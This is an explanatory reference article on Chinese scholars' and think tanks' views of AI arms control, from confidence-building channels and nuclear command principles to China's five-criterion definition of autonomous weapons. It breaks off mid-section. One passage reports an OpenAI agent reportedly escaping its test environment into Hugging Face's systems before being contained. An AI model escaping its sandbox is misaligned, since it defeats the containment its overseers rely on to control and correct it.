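# Would China Accept AI Arms Control? Assessments by Chinese Scholars and Think Tanks

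## The question and the people who answer it

Arms control is the set of restraints that states agree to place on the research, production, deployment or use of weapons, or on the facilities, activities and people behind them. The best-known agreements concern nuclear arms. Diplomats and researchers now discuss whether similar restraints could cover artificial intelligence (AI), including both its use in weapons and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, so an agreement that excluded either one would leave much of the danger in place.

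Beijing set out its official position on AI arms control in position papers and summit statements from 2021 to 2026. Chinese security scholars, think tanks, military academics and AI researchers have also written about the limits that China could or should accept. Their work gives outsiders one of the best views of the debate inside the country, but it needs careful reading because most of these writers have some tie to the state and few of them set out to predict what their government will sign.

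### Three objects and five levels

The question "Would China accept AI arms control?" has no single answer because a government can welcome one kind of limit and refuse another. A limit may apply to military uses of AI in weapons, intelligence analysis and the systems through which commanders give orders. Or it may apply to the development of frontier AI, restricting how powerful a model anyone may build for any purpose. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, is a separate issue because a government may favour a limit and still object to the checks.

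Commitments also differ in depth, so the table sorts them into five levels. These levels were created for this reference to compare authors who use different vocabularies, and negotiators do not use them.

| Level | What the state undertakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principle | To endorse a rule in words | The statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons |
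| Confidence-building measure | To communicate or give notice, while keeping every capability | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Ban on a use | To forgo one application of a technology that it may otherwise develop | A treaty against weapons that select and attack people without human intervention |
| Limit on development | To refrain from building certain systems at all | A ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train one model |
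| Inspection | To let outsiders examine its facilities, systems or records | Foreign inspectors in a data centre, checking that ceiling |

The US-Soviet hotline shows how little a confidence-building measure requires of states and why they may still want one. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, recall that during the Cuban Missile Crisis Washington took close to twelve hours to receive and decode one critical message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, and their leaders first used it formally during the Six-Day War of 1967. The link gave leaders time to find out what was happening before they acted, without removing any missiles or settling any disputes.

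The levels run roughly from easiest to hardest for a government to accept, but the order is not fixed. A country may lose more from a ban on a weapon its army already relies on than from a ceiling on models it could not build anyway. But a country that is behind may see a ceiling as a way of freezing the gap. A government can also accept one level and reject the next, for example by signing a ban on a use while rejecting every inspection that would make the ban verifiable. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that "China supports limits on military AI" unless they know which limit is meant.

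The last level also overlaps only partly with verification, because states can check some promises from a distance, for instance with satellites, without admitting inspectors.

### Some terms from nuclear strategy

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the study of nuclear weapons.

A *security dilemma* arises when one state arms itself to feel safer and its rival, unable to tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, arms in response. Both spend more and feel less secure, even though neither may have wanted a fight. AI fits this pattern well because a state can count its rival's tanks but cannot easily see what its rival's software can do.

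*Second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A country that has it can wait in a crisis, since attacking it first would not disarm it. *Strategic stability* is the wider condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to expand their arsenals. AI could weaken both by improving reconnaissance, even if it controls no weapons. If software could sift satellite images and other data well enough to find most of a country's mobile missile launchers, that country might fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to fire early. Strategists call this predicament "use it or lose it".

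*Track II dialogue* means talks between unofficial experts from two or more countries, often with officials informed of the results. (In "Track 1.5" talks, officials also take part.) The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing holds such talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington, and between 2024 and 2025 it held four with European experts. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how participants from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities worked through invented incidents, including one in which a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian ship. The organisers recommended inviting defence and foreign-policy officials to later rounds as observers. Unlike negotiators, the participants cannot commit their governments, and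 the experts hope that someone who can will hear about the talks.

### Who writes, and for whom they work

China has more than 1,900 think tanks. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by the German China research institute MERICS, sorts them by legal position. "Official" think tanks are units of Party or government bodies. "Semi-official" ones belong to universities or similar public organisations, whose Party committees can veto the think tanks' activities. "Civil" ones register as private organisations but need a state-approved sponsor. According to MERICS, the official institutes have the most direct influence on policy and the least freedom in their research, although much critical discussion may go on inside them, out of public view.

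CISS is in the semi-official group. Tsinghua founded it in November 2018, and it has run a project on AI and international security since 2019. By its own account, it takes research commissions from the ministries of Foreign Affairs, of Science and Technology, and of Finance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, as CISS's leader. Its director, Da Wei, spent over two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations before coming to Tsinghua, according to *Da Wei*, a short biography from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Zhou Bo, one of its senior fellows, is a former senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army. CISS also publishes work by outsiders, including essays by professors at Tongji and Peking universities in its 2026 volume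 on China and the United States.

Government-affiliated institutes are formally closer to the state, though how close is disputed. The China Institute of International Studies is a direct subsidiary of the Foreign Ministry. Xin (2019), in *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks' Policy Influence*, explains that the Shanghai city government funds the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) and appoints its staff, while the Foreign Ministry issues most of the guidance on its research. SIIS calls itself a "foreign ministry-accredited policy advisory institution" and runs a centre on cyberspace governance jointly with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body for internet policy. Xin, who studied meetings about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, found SIIS closer to the central ministries than to policymakers in its own city. In *Do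 China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, the political scientist Sabine Mokry (2025) classes SIIS as relatively distant from the central state, citing its largely informal national ties and limited participation in government advisory groups. The two findings are compatible, since SIIS may be closer to the central ministries than to Shanghai's government and still have weaker ties to the leadership than institutes in Beijing.

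The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is harder to classify. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) describes the association as a nonprofit, nongovernmental organisation, founded in August 2001 and holding consultative status at the United Nations since 2005. Yet a vice foreign minister spoke at its change of leadership in March 2024. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Leadership Transition Assembly* (2024) records his hope that the association would make "new and greater contributions" to China's diplomacy, which a ministry would rarely say to an independent critic. University institutes can also carry official labels. IIS Fudan, the international studies institute of Fudan University in Shanghai, has been a "Key Cooperative Research Institute" of the Foreign Ministry since 2013.

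Military academics belong to the organisation that arms control would restrict. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha is affiliated with the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The university is known for engineering, including work on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, but according to MDWiki's *National University of Defense Technology*, it absorbed five military colleges in 2017, including the army's College of International Relations. That merger helps explain why it also has scholars of strategy and diplomacy.

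AI scientists and safety organisations form the loosest group. Its best-known members are academics with independent reputations and good access to officials. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, convenes discussions on safety. In February 2025 several leading institutions came together as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues, who conducted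 dozens of interviews, judge its claim to government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They also found that its main task was to represent China abroad, and saw few signs that it had any power over developers at home.

None of these people decides what China signs. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, sets the direction of foreign policy, and a commission under Xi brings together the views of the Foreign Ministry, the military and the State Council. At the working level, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department organises policy drafting and treaty negotiations.

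### Advice, advocacy and prediction

A scholar who writes in a Chinese journal that Beijing should propose a rule requiring states to notify each other of accidents with military AI is giving *advice*. If the same scholar writes in an English-language newspaper that Washington should drop its hostility and join China in adopting the rule, that is *advocacy*, an attempt to persuade an audience. Only a statement such as "Beijing will sign if the rule is voluntary" is a *prediction*. Predictions are the rarest of the three, and most of the literature is about what China or the United States should do.

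One text can do several of these jobs at once. In Mokry's account, Chinese experts shape policy, reproduce official narratives and explain China's positions to foreigners, and the same people fill all three roles. Their advice is still some evidence about the future. Mokry traced cases in which experts' ideas later appeared in official language, and found that it mattered how close the experts were to the state and how clearly the state had signalled that it wanted expertise. Analysts at SIIS, for example, influenced official thinking on reform of the world economic system when the leadership was asking think tanks for input. But her evidence concerns foreign-policy rhetoric, and adopting a scholar's proposed limit on weapons would mean giving up a capability, which adopting a phrase about global governance does not. An idea can be acceptable enough to publish without anyone in power having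 accepted it.

### Why open disagreement is rare

Written rules are part of the explanation. In January 2015 the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued guidelines for think tanks, available in English as DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks* (2015). Their first principle is Party leadership, including "Party management of think tanks". Without permission, researchers may not openly publish results on topics that Party committees or governments have commissioned or that touch national security. These restrictions cover much of the work on military AI. The frankest assessments of what China could concede may well be in internal reports that no outsider will read, and the work that is published has been screened. The guidelines also encourage debate between different policy recommendations, so the leadership does want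 options, provided that the debate stays within set limits.

Pressure on individuals has grown since. According to Mokry, after 2016 the authorities tightened the vetting of university scholars' publications in China and abroad and restricted their travel and meetings with foreigners. Investigations and dismissals of scholars rose sharply from 2017. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026) attributes self-censorship among scholars in China to Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from peers. Unofficial talks only partly relieve this pressure. MERICS reports that the authorities also expect Chinese participants in Track 1.5 and Track II meetings to keep to official talking points with foreigners.

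*The Media Role of Chinese Foreign Policy Experts* (2021), a study of commentaries from three major institutes, found substantial variety of opinion among the experts, although political constraints and skewed incentives held them back. People of sufficient standing can go further. On 15 September 2021 the retired ambassador Sha Zukang, once China's chief negotiator for the treaty banning nuclear tests, suggested changes to China's nuclear weapons policy in a speech marking the arms control association's twentieth anniversary. He then gave an English translation to the newsletter Pekingnology, which published it as *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*.

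Even when a Chinese author clearly departs from the official line, the reason is unclear. MERICS suggests three explanations, using Chinese comments on Russia's war in Ukraine, including Zhou Bo's. The author may have the courage to disagree. The authorities may tolerate the dissent because it is useful to them, for instance by making China look more flexible to foreign governments. Or the authorities may have arranged it. MERICS considers deliberate messaging more likely when the text appears in a foreign language or on a foreign platform, but does not rule it out for articles published only in Chinese. An English-language essay offering a concession on AI is therefore weaker evidence that Beijing would make it than the same offer to Chinese readers, and a signed official commitment would be stronger evidence than either.

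## What Tsinghua's security center publishes

In June 2026 CISS published five short essays on AI in China and the United States, in English and Chinese editions. The introduction links them to the meeting in Beijing a month earlier, at which Xi and President Trump agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. At least one essay was written before that agreement, since Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, refers in it to Trump's "upcoming visit". Another, by the CISS fellow Sun Chenghao, was posted on the center's website on 14 May and does not mention the new dialogue. The essays mostly offer suggestions for official talks that did not yet have an agenda. CISS already had long experience of unofficial talks, having held 14 rounds with Brookings by then.

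### Nuclear weapons, and principles first

Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggests two ways to build on the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither government had added any detail to that statement by May 2026, according to Newstimes' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

The first is to widen it. China and the United States could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, promote it at the United Nations, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. The second is to make it more precise. Experts would divide nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into steps of deployment and decision, then look for the risks AI brings to each. The aim is to find red lines both sides can accept, meaning specific uses of AI that must never occur.

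Sun does reject a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders direct nuclear forces. He calls such a ban "unrealistic" and says both sides should also weigh the benefits of AI there, though he does not name them. In an earlier CISS paper in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) report one possible benefit. Better intelligence analysis could give nuclear powers more reliable information about a rival whose intentions they cannot read, which would make deterrence more stable. A person could still make the launch decision while software sorts the sensor data that person sees. Sun's position therefore gives no reason to hope that the 2024 statement will lead to nuclear forces without AI.

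On military matters more broadly, Sun recommends that the two governments promote and deepen principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, verification is difficult, and trust is low. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese and US experts agree AI use defence sector must be restricted* reports Sun saying, on the sidelines of a forum in Hong Kong, that regulating military AI could be common ground for the two countries. The two positions are consistent if the common ground consists of principles.

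In the English edition, Sun wants to turn a bilateral understanding into "a multilateral one". The Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), goes further. In it, Sun calls for multilateral norms that are more inclusive and more *binding*, and the text specifies that the principle could cover conventional strategic weapons of great destructive power. A binding norm would ban a use, which is one level above the shared principle in the English text. Because the more demanding version is the one for Chinese readers, it is harder to dismiss as a show for Washington. It is still one scholar's advice, and the binding stage would come only after several other nuclear powers had agreed.

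### A channel for accidents

Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the least hopeful essay in the volume by Xiao and colleagues. Qi writes that neither China nor the United States is willing or likely to make concessions on military advantage in AI on its own initiative. This is one of the few predictions in this literature. It concerns only one-sided concessions and leaves room for a trade in which both countries give something up.

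Qi thinks the rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because China and the United States each want to use the new technology to change the balance in their own favour, as well as to keep what they have. If so, assurances of peaceful intent will not help much, because each side's suspicion of the other is partly correct.

The danger also grows with the level at which armies use AI. Qi expects the effects to stay fairly contained in individual weapons and support systems, where the competition is most direct. When AI helps to run whole theatres of war, a local incident can escalate faster than commanders can follow. At the strategic level, AI may threaten second-strike capability, and Qi suggests a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first as one safeguard. AI at that level is spread through large systems of people and machines, so governments have to manage the whole system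 rather than a few tools. This is hard to do with traditional arms control, which works best on things that can be counted, such as missiles.

Qi's main proposal is therefore a communication channel between the two countries with a deliberately narrow purpose. They would use it to establish whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, how far it extends, and whether someone has faked it. If an American surveillance drone suddenly turned towards the Chinese coast, for example, the American side would send a short standard message giving the time window, the sector affected, how confident it is about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps it has taken to contain the problem. It would not have to explain who was at fault. Qi uses "verify" to mean checking a fact during a crisis, not checking whether the other side keeps an agreement.

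Qi also raises the possibility of sharing some testing practices and safety information, "perhaps even, in the future". In multilateral forums, China and the United States could jointly support a minimal principle that armed forces may use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions and in certain ways, even before anyone has worked out how to apply it.

Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, extends the hotline idea to disinformation. A fabricated video can do damage within hours, while forensic experts may need days or weeks to examine it. Dong would add a consultation period of a few hours to the existing crisis channels so that the two governments can talk before they respond politically. Dong also wants labels that show the origin of AI-generated content to be readable in both countries.

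Xiao's own essay gives the general reason for such channels, which is that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. Xiao recommends more expert dialogue on frontier risks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Xiao then writes that Washington needs "a shift in mindset" but asks for no equivalent change in Beijing, which is advocacy in the terms set out earlier.

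### Xiao Qian's agenda for the official talks

Three months later, Xiao (2026) came closer to a working programme in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The paper borrows its structure from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and sorts the risks of frontier AI into misuse by nonstate actors, malfunctions and systemic risks.

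Xiao considers misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, since terrorists and criminal groups threaten both countries. The two governments would first address cyber attacks and biological misuse. They could agree on categories of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. In trade and investment rules, a negative list names what is off limits and leaves everything else open. Xiao does not specify whose activities the lists would cover. The governments would give up nothing unless the lists covered their own cyber forces as well as criminals, in which case the lists would be a real, though voluntary, restraint.

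For malfunctions, Xiao sees room to agree on how to evaluate models, what testing to expect before release, how to report incidents and how to classify risks. A joint technical working group would meet regularly. Scientists would also need places to talk, online or in third countries, without fearing that attending might make later travel harder. Xiao thinks systemic risks, such as harm to children and the effects on jobs and education, may be the least politically sensitive and therefore an easy place to show goodwill.

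Xiao discusses accidents separately, citing an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. In such cases, the people who understand the problem work in companies and universities, but governments have the authority to act, a mismatch Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap." Xiao doubts that either government is ready for a full crisis mechanism and suggests that the relevant agencies start by naming emergency contact points, which could grow into something more formal.

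The article is also more even-handed than the June essay. Xiao writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. Beijing, Xiao adds, asks for substantive technical talks but "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives" for them, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items. This criticism is mild, and it may do Beijing little harm because it appeared in English. It is still valuable information, because it shows the deputy director of a center that does commissioned research for the Foreign Ministry saying in September 2026 that China had not published what it wanted from the talks. Claims to know Beijing's negotiating position in detail therefore call for caution.

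Official contacts moved quickly after that. On 21 September China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. Xi then visited the United States. Afterwards, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said the governments had held "the first AI Dialogue", planned another round for November and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

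The channel resembles what Xiao and Qi had proposed, but this does not show that their essays led to it. Experts from both countries had discussed such ideas for years, and officials may already have had the same plan. The agreement does show that Beijing will accept a confidence-building measure of this type. The ambassador did not say which agencies would use the channel or what they would have to report.

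### No ceiling and no pause

The table places the main proposals on the five levels of commitment.

| Proposal | Author | Level |
|---|---|---|
| More nuclear powers endorse human control of nuclear weapons | Sun | Shared principle |
| Binding norms that also cover conventional strategic weapons (Chinese edition) | Sun | Ban on a use |
| Red lines for AI in nuclear command systems | Sun | Ban on a use |
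| Minimal conditions for using AI-enabled weapons | Qi | Shared principle |
| Channel for clarifying AI anomalies | Qi | Confidence-building measure |
| Limited sharing of testing practices | Qi | Confidence-building measure |
| Hours for consultation over suspected fakes | Dong | Confidence-building measure |
| Voluntary negative lists of cyber activities | Xiao | Between a shared principle and a ban on a use |
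| Common expectations for testing before release | Xiao | Shared principle |
| Emergency contact points | Xiao | Confidence-building measure |
| None | | Limit on development |
| None | | Inspection |

Two of these placements are debatable. A voluntary negative list covers what a ban would but isn't binding, so it falls between levels. Common expectations for testing come nearest to a limit on development, because a developer might have to delay a model that fails. But they concern the release of a model that already exists, and Xiao does not suggest that anyone should avoid building it.

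The five June essays and Xiao's September article neither propose nor argue against a cap on the computing power used to train a model, a pause in development or inspections by foreigners. The writers may consider such limits hopeless, think them undesirable, or prefer not to raise them in print. Sun's remark about NC3 shows that a CISS author can openly reject an ambitious ban, so the silence on training caps should not be read as a coded refusal. But these writers know the unofficial talks well and were trying to fill an agenda for two governments, and they did not include a ceiling on frontier AI.

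An essay by Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares how the two countries are approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and reason across many domains. The United States follows a "model-centric path", concentrating resources on ever more capable models from a few large companies. China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and according to Lu its approach relies mainly on innovation in applications. The state builds computing networks and data systems and spreads AI through industry and public administration, without relying entirely on a breakthrough at the frontier. Lu argues that the American approach could stall if its chosen technical route fails, while China's is expensive to coordinate and makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict.

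Lu's essay is a useful description of official strategy, but it does not reveal what China would give up. It is weak evidence that a ceiling on the largest models would do China little harm, and Lu does not make that claim. Lu describes general-purpose AI as a foundation for national development and the computing networks that support it as part of the plan. A government that sees AI this way may not welcome a limit on it. China's companies are also more concerned with the frontier than its planning documents suggest. Xiao notes in September that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai had both discussed AGI in public, and that the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had shocked Silicon Valley because it came so close to the leading American systems.

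### Cooperation under chip restrictions

Shortly before the May summit, Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quoted Sun as saying that China probably wants Washington to keep AI governance separate from "technological containment", a phrase Chinese writers generally use for measures such as American limits on advanced chip exports. If Beijing believes that Washington is using chip controls to hold back Chinese AI, it has reason to suspect that a safety agreement would serve the same purpose. Sun (2026), an earlier video summary in *AI Competition and Consensus*, also mentions concern over technology controls but adds that the two countries share important interests.

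Xiao makes a narrower request in the September article, arguing that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Xiao does not ask Washington there to lift the controls already in force, and does not make their removal a condition for talks. Xiao does object to some of them, and complained in China Daily in February 2025 that Chinese companies had lost opportunities in Southeast Asia after Washington put them on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

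Trump and Xi apparently did not discuss chip export controls at their May summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the subject had not come up, although Trump's comments suggested some talk of shared AI safety standards. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the omission partly to Beijing, which needed relief from the controls less as China worked towards self-sufficiency in technology.

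Despite the chip controls, China agreed to talks and, four months later, to an incident channel. China gave up little in either step. The link Sun draws may matter much more for a limit on development, because China would have to trust that the limit was not another way to preserve an American lead.

### From weapons to incidents

The center's older papers had a different emphasis. On 14 December 2021, a day after China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference, CISS published *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a report by its researcher Zhu Rongsheng. Zhu (2021) called for restraint in the research, deployment and use of AI weapons and wanted the major powers to settle their bottom lines quickly. Zhu noted that most expert schemes for classifying such weapons prohibit machines that can evolve by themselves, machines that attack people autonomously, and the use of AI in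 nuclear weapons. Some of these prohibitions would limit what states may develop, and the 2026 essays propose no limits of that kind.

Zhu worried about speed. The report cites a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which the United States and China had both deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia. The two sides had little communication and events on the battlefield moved very fast, so they lost control of the crisis and ended up in a limited war.

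The 2021 report was also more one-sided. Zhu criticised the United States for promising human control over nuclear launches while putting AI into the B-2, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons, and said it was responsible for closing such gaps. The report presented China as the model of caution, based on China's official account of how safely it manages its nuclear forces. It is easy for Chinese scholars to recommend an agreement under which the United States would accept most of the restraints.

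Two of the report's other suggestions have been partly fulfilled. Zhu wanted military AI on the agenda of official dialogue and noted that no dedicated official channel existed. The governments held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but waited more than two years before the next, and Sun still advises against substantive military talks. Zhu also proposed a joint Chinese-American glossary of AI terms, modelled on an earlier one for nuclear security. By June 2026 the Chinese and American teams had each published three reports on terminology.

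By 2023 the tone was more sceptical. Zhu and colleagues reviewed three routes to international rules: agreements among major powers modelled on nuclear arms control, a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and professional norms among the people who build the technology. They argue that no single proposal will dominate in the short term, because states, campaigners and engineers keep influencing one another while pushing for different outcomes.

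They were especially doubtful about the ban. Campaigners hoped to repeat their success against landmines, but states cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is, while landmines are easy to define. Autonomous weapons are also more useful to armies, and there were no photographs of maimed victims to shame governments into action. States could also deflect moral pressure, for instance by placing the weapons deep in the ocean, far from civilians. Zhu and colleagues add that a hasty total ban would hold back civilian AI and the growth of the digital economy. That objection would apply even more strongly to a cap on general-purpose models, which the paper does not discuss.

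The same month, Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, reported from an international summit on military AI in the Netherlands that attention was moving from equipment to behaviour, with diplomats talking less about which weapons to prohibit and more about what counted as responsible use. They offered three explanations: nobody had defined the technology well enough to restrict it, the technically strong states might want to secure their lead before accepting limits on hardware, and whoever defined "responsible AI" first would gain influence over the rules. They had the United States in mind. Three years later, the proposals from CISS are also almost entirely about behaviour, and the second explanation now fits China at least as well as the first.

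Zhu and colleagues did suggest that China and the United States might agree not to hand control of nuclear command systems to AI. Twenty months later, Xi and Biden issued a statement on nearly the same point. They also suggested writing rules for particular situations instead of for a whole class of weapons. For example, an AI weapon might attack troops beside a dam and flood the civilians downstream, so states could agree in advance how to treat such targets. Xiao's September article includes a version of this idea for protecting infrastructure from cyber attacks. In the 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues also asked how anyone would detect a violation if an agreement outlawed, say, secretly corrupting an enemy's data. They had no answer, and the later CISS essays do not supply one.

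## What Chinese-language journals advise on military AI

The CISS essays discuss what China and the United States could do together and contain almost no advice on how China should arm itself. By contrast, two articles in Chinese academic journals, published five years apart by authors at different institutions, both recommend that China strengthen its own military AI while it campaigns for international limits.

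Long Kun and Xu Nengwu of the National University of Defense Technology wrote the earlier article, in 2020. They find that the major powers' military incentives outweigh their interest in controlling autonomous weapons. They still support banning fully autonomous lethal weapons through a new protocol. The protocol would fit most naturally in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that states extend by adding a protocol for each type of weapon. China (2025) still called the convention the most appropriate forum in November 2025. But the convention works by consensus, so any major power can block a new rule.

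Long and Xu support a ban on two conditions. The definition of a banned weapon should exclude existing systems, and China should prepare for the talks to fail and avoid restricting itself in the meantime. The ban is what they recommend, but their view of the major powers' incentives is closer to a prediction. Since China is a major power too, that prediction gives little reason to expect much restraint from Beijing.

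The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association was just as doubtful, for a different reason, in a 2019 paper written in English for a foreign audience. It compares military AI to electricity and concludes that "no country could be banned from using AI". It also considers an agreement on algorithms like the Cold War missile agreements unlikely "given the current state of major power relations". It recommends self-restraint, confidence-building measures, a legal framework for military AI, and a definition that distinguishes between the autonomy of mines, drones and missiles.

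*Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance*, a Chinese journal article, describes arms control as having advanced faster for autonomous weapons than in other fields, and mentions the group of government experts that states had set up under the convention. Long and Xu saw less progress, but the two views are compatible, because diplomats can set up a forum quickly and then spend years in it without agreeing. Huang Zhong (2020), by contrast, calls a new arms race in intelligent weapons unavoidable in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力*.

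### Five criteria and one loitering munition

There is a practical reason to spare existing weapons, as Long and Xu wish to do. The association's paper lists the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome among weapons that can already identify and strike targets by themselves. Navies and cities rely on such defences against incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Few of the states that own these defences would join a treaty that outlawed them.

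Under the official Chinese definition, a ban would exempt much more than missile defences. On 13 April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), the delegation said in reply to the campaign's question that it did not support a ban on developing or producing them. Even so, China was more open to a treaty than France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, which all rejected negotiations on new law at the same meeting.

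A few days earlier, China had submitted a position paper listing five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes all five and reads the definition as covering only weapons that have all of them.

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. An operator might send one to search a valley for armoured vehicles. In this example, the software picks a vehicle and attacks without human approval, but the operator can recall the weapon until its final dive.

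| Criterion | What the 2018 paper requires | The recallable munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload large enough to kill | Meets it |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful: nobody approves the target, but the operator can still intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | Fails it |
| Indiscriminate effect | Killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Fails it, because it looks only for armoured vehicles |
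| Evolution | Learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond human expectations | Fails it, because its software stays the same after launch |

The munition clearly meets one criterion, arguably meets a second, and fails three. The proposed ban would therefore not restrict its use, even though it selects which crew to kill without human input, a decision most campaigners want humans to make. Removing the recall function would not change the result, since the weapon would still discriminate between targets and would still not learn. Even a simple landmine would be allowed because it does not learn, although it kills without human involvement, cannot be called off and harms whoever steps on it.

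Under this definition, the ban would require China to give up very little. It would cover only weapons that are all of the following: lethal, impossible to stop, unable to tell soldiers from civilians, and able to learn things their makers did not foresee. It is hard to imagine a commander ordering such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

According to a United Nations summary of the April 2018 talks, delegations discussed lethality, self-learning and a "stop button" as possible characteristics of autonomous weapons, so these features did not come from China alone. The difficulty is that China's definition requires all of its features at once. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, which excerpts an article from the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, calls the resulting threshold extremely high, but Chinese delegates interviewed for that article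 did not consider the definition narrow.

In a later working paper, China (2022) used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added that the list was not exhaustive. If a weapon must meet every criterion to be banned, adding more would make the banned class even smaller. China also proposed a second class of "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control. This class would probably include the recallable munition.

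Much then depends on how much human control is enough. A Tsinghua CISS report on this question draws on 21 interviews with national delegations and six meetings of the expert group. According to the report, "human control" was still a vague concept, which left states free to interpret it in their own way. A state's interpretation tended to reflect its defence research capacity, negotiating resources and past experience of using force. Governments with different arsenals can therefore endorse the phrase without agreeing on which weapons it rules out.

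A narrow ban can still be useful. In December 2016 China cited the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as its model. That protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not their development. It also allows armies to use other lasers, such as rangefinders, that may blind someone by accident. China's later insistence on banning use alone is consistent with this precedent. But states could have built and deployed the lasers that the protocol banned, whereas probably nobody wants a weapon that meets the five criteria.

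### American AI and China's second strike

The second article, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang 2025), is about how American military AI affects strategic stability between China and the United States. It appeared in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Ding Yi works at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao at Fudan University, both civilian universities.

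Following classic nuclear deterrence theory, they divide strategic stability into *crisis stability*, which concerns the incentive to strike first, and *arms-race stability*, which concerns the incentive to build more weapons. They think American military AI damages both.

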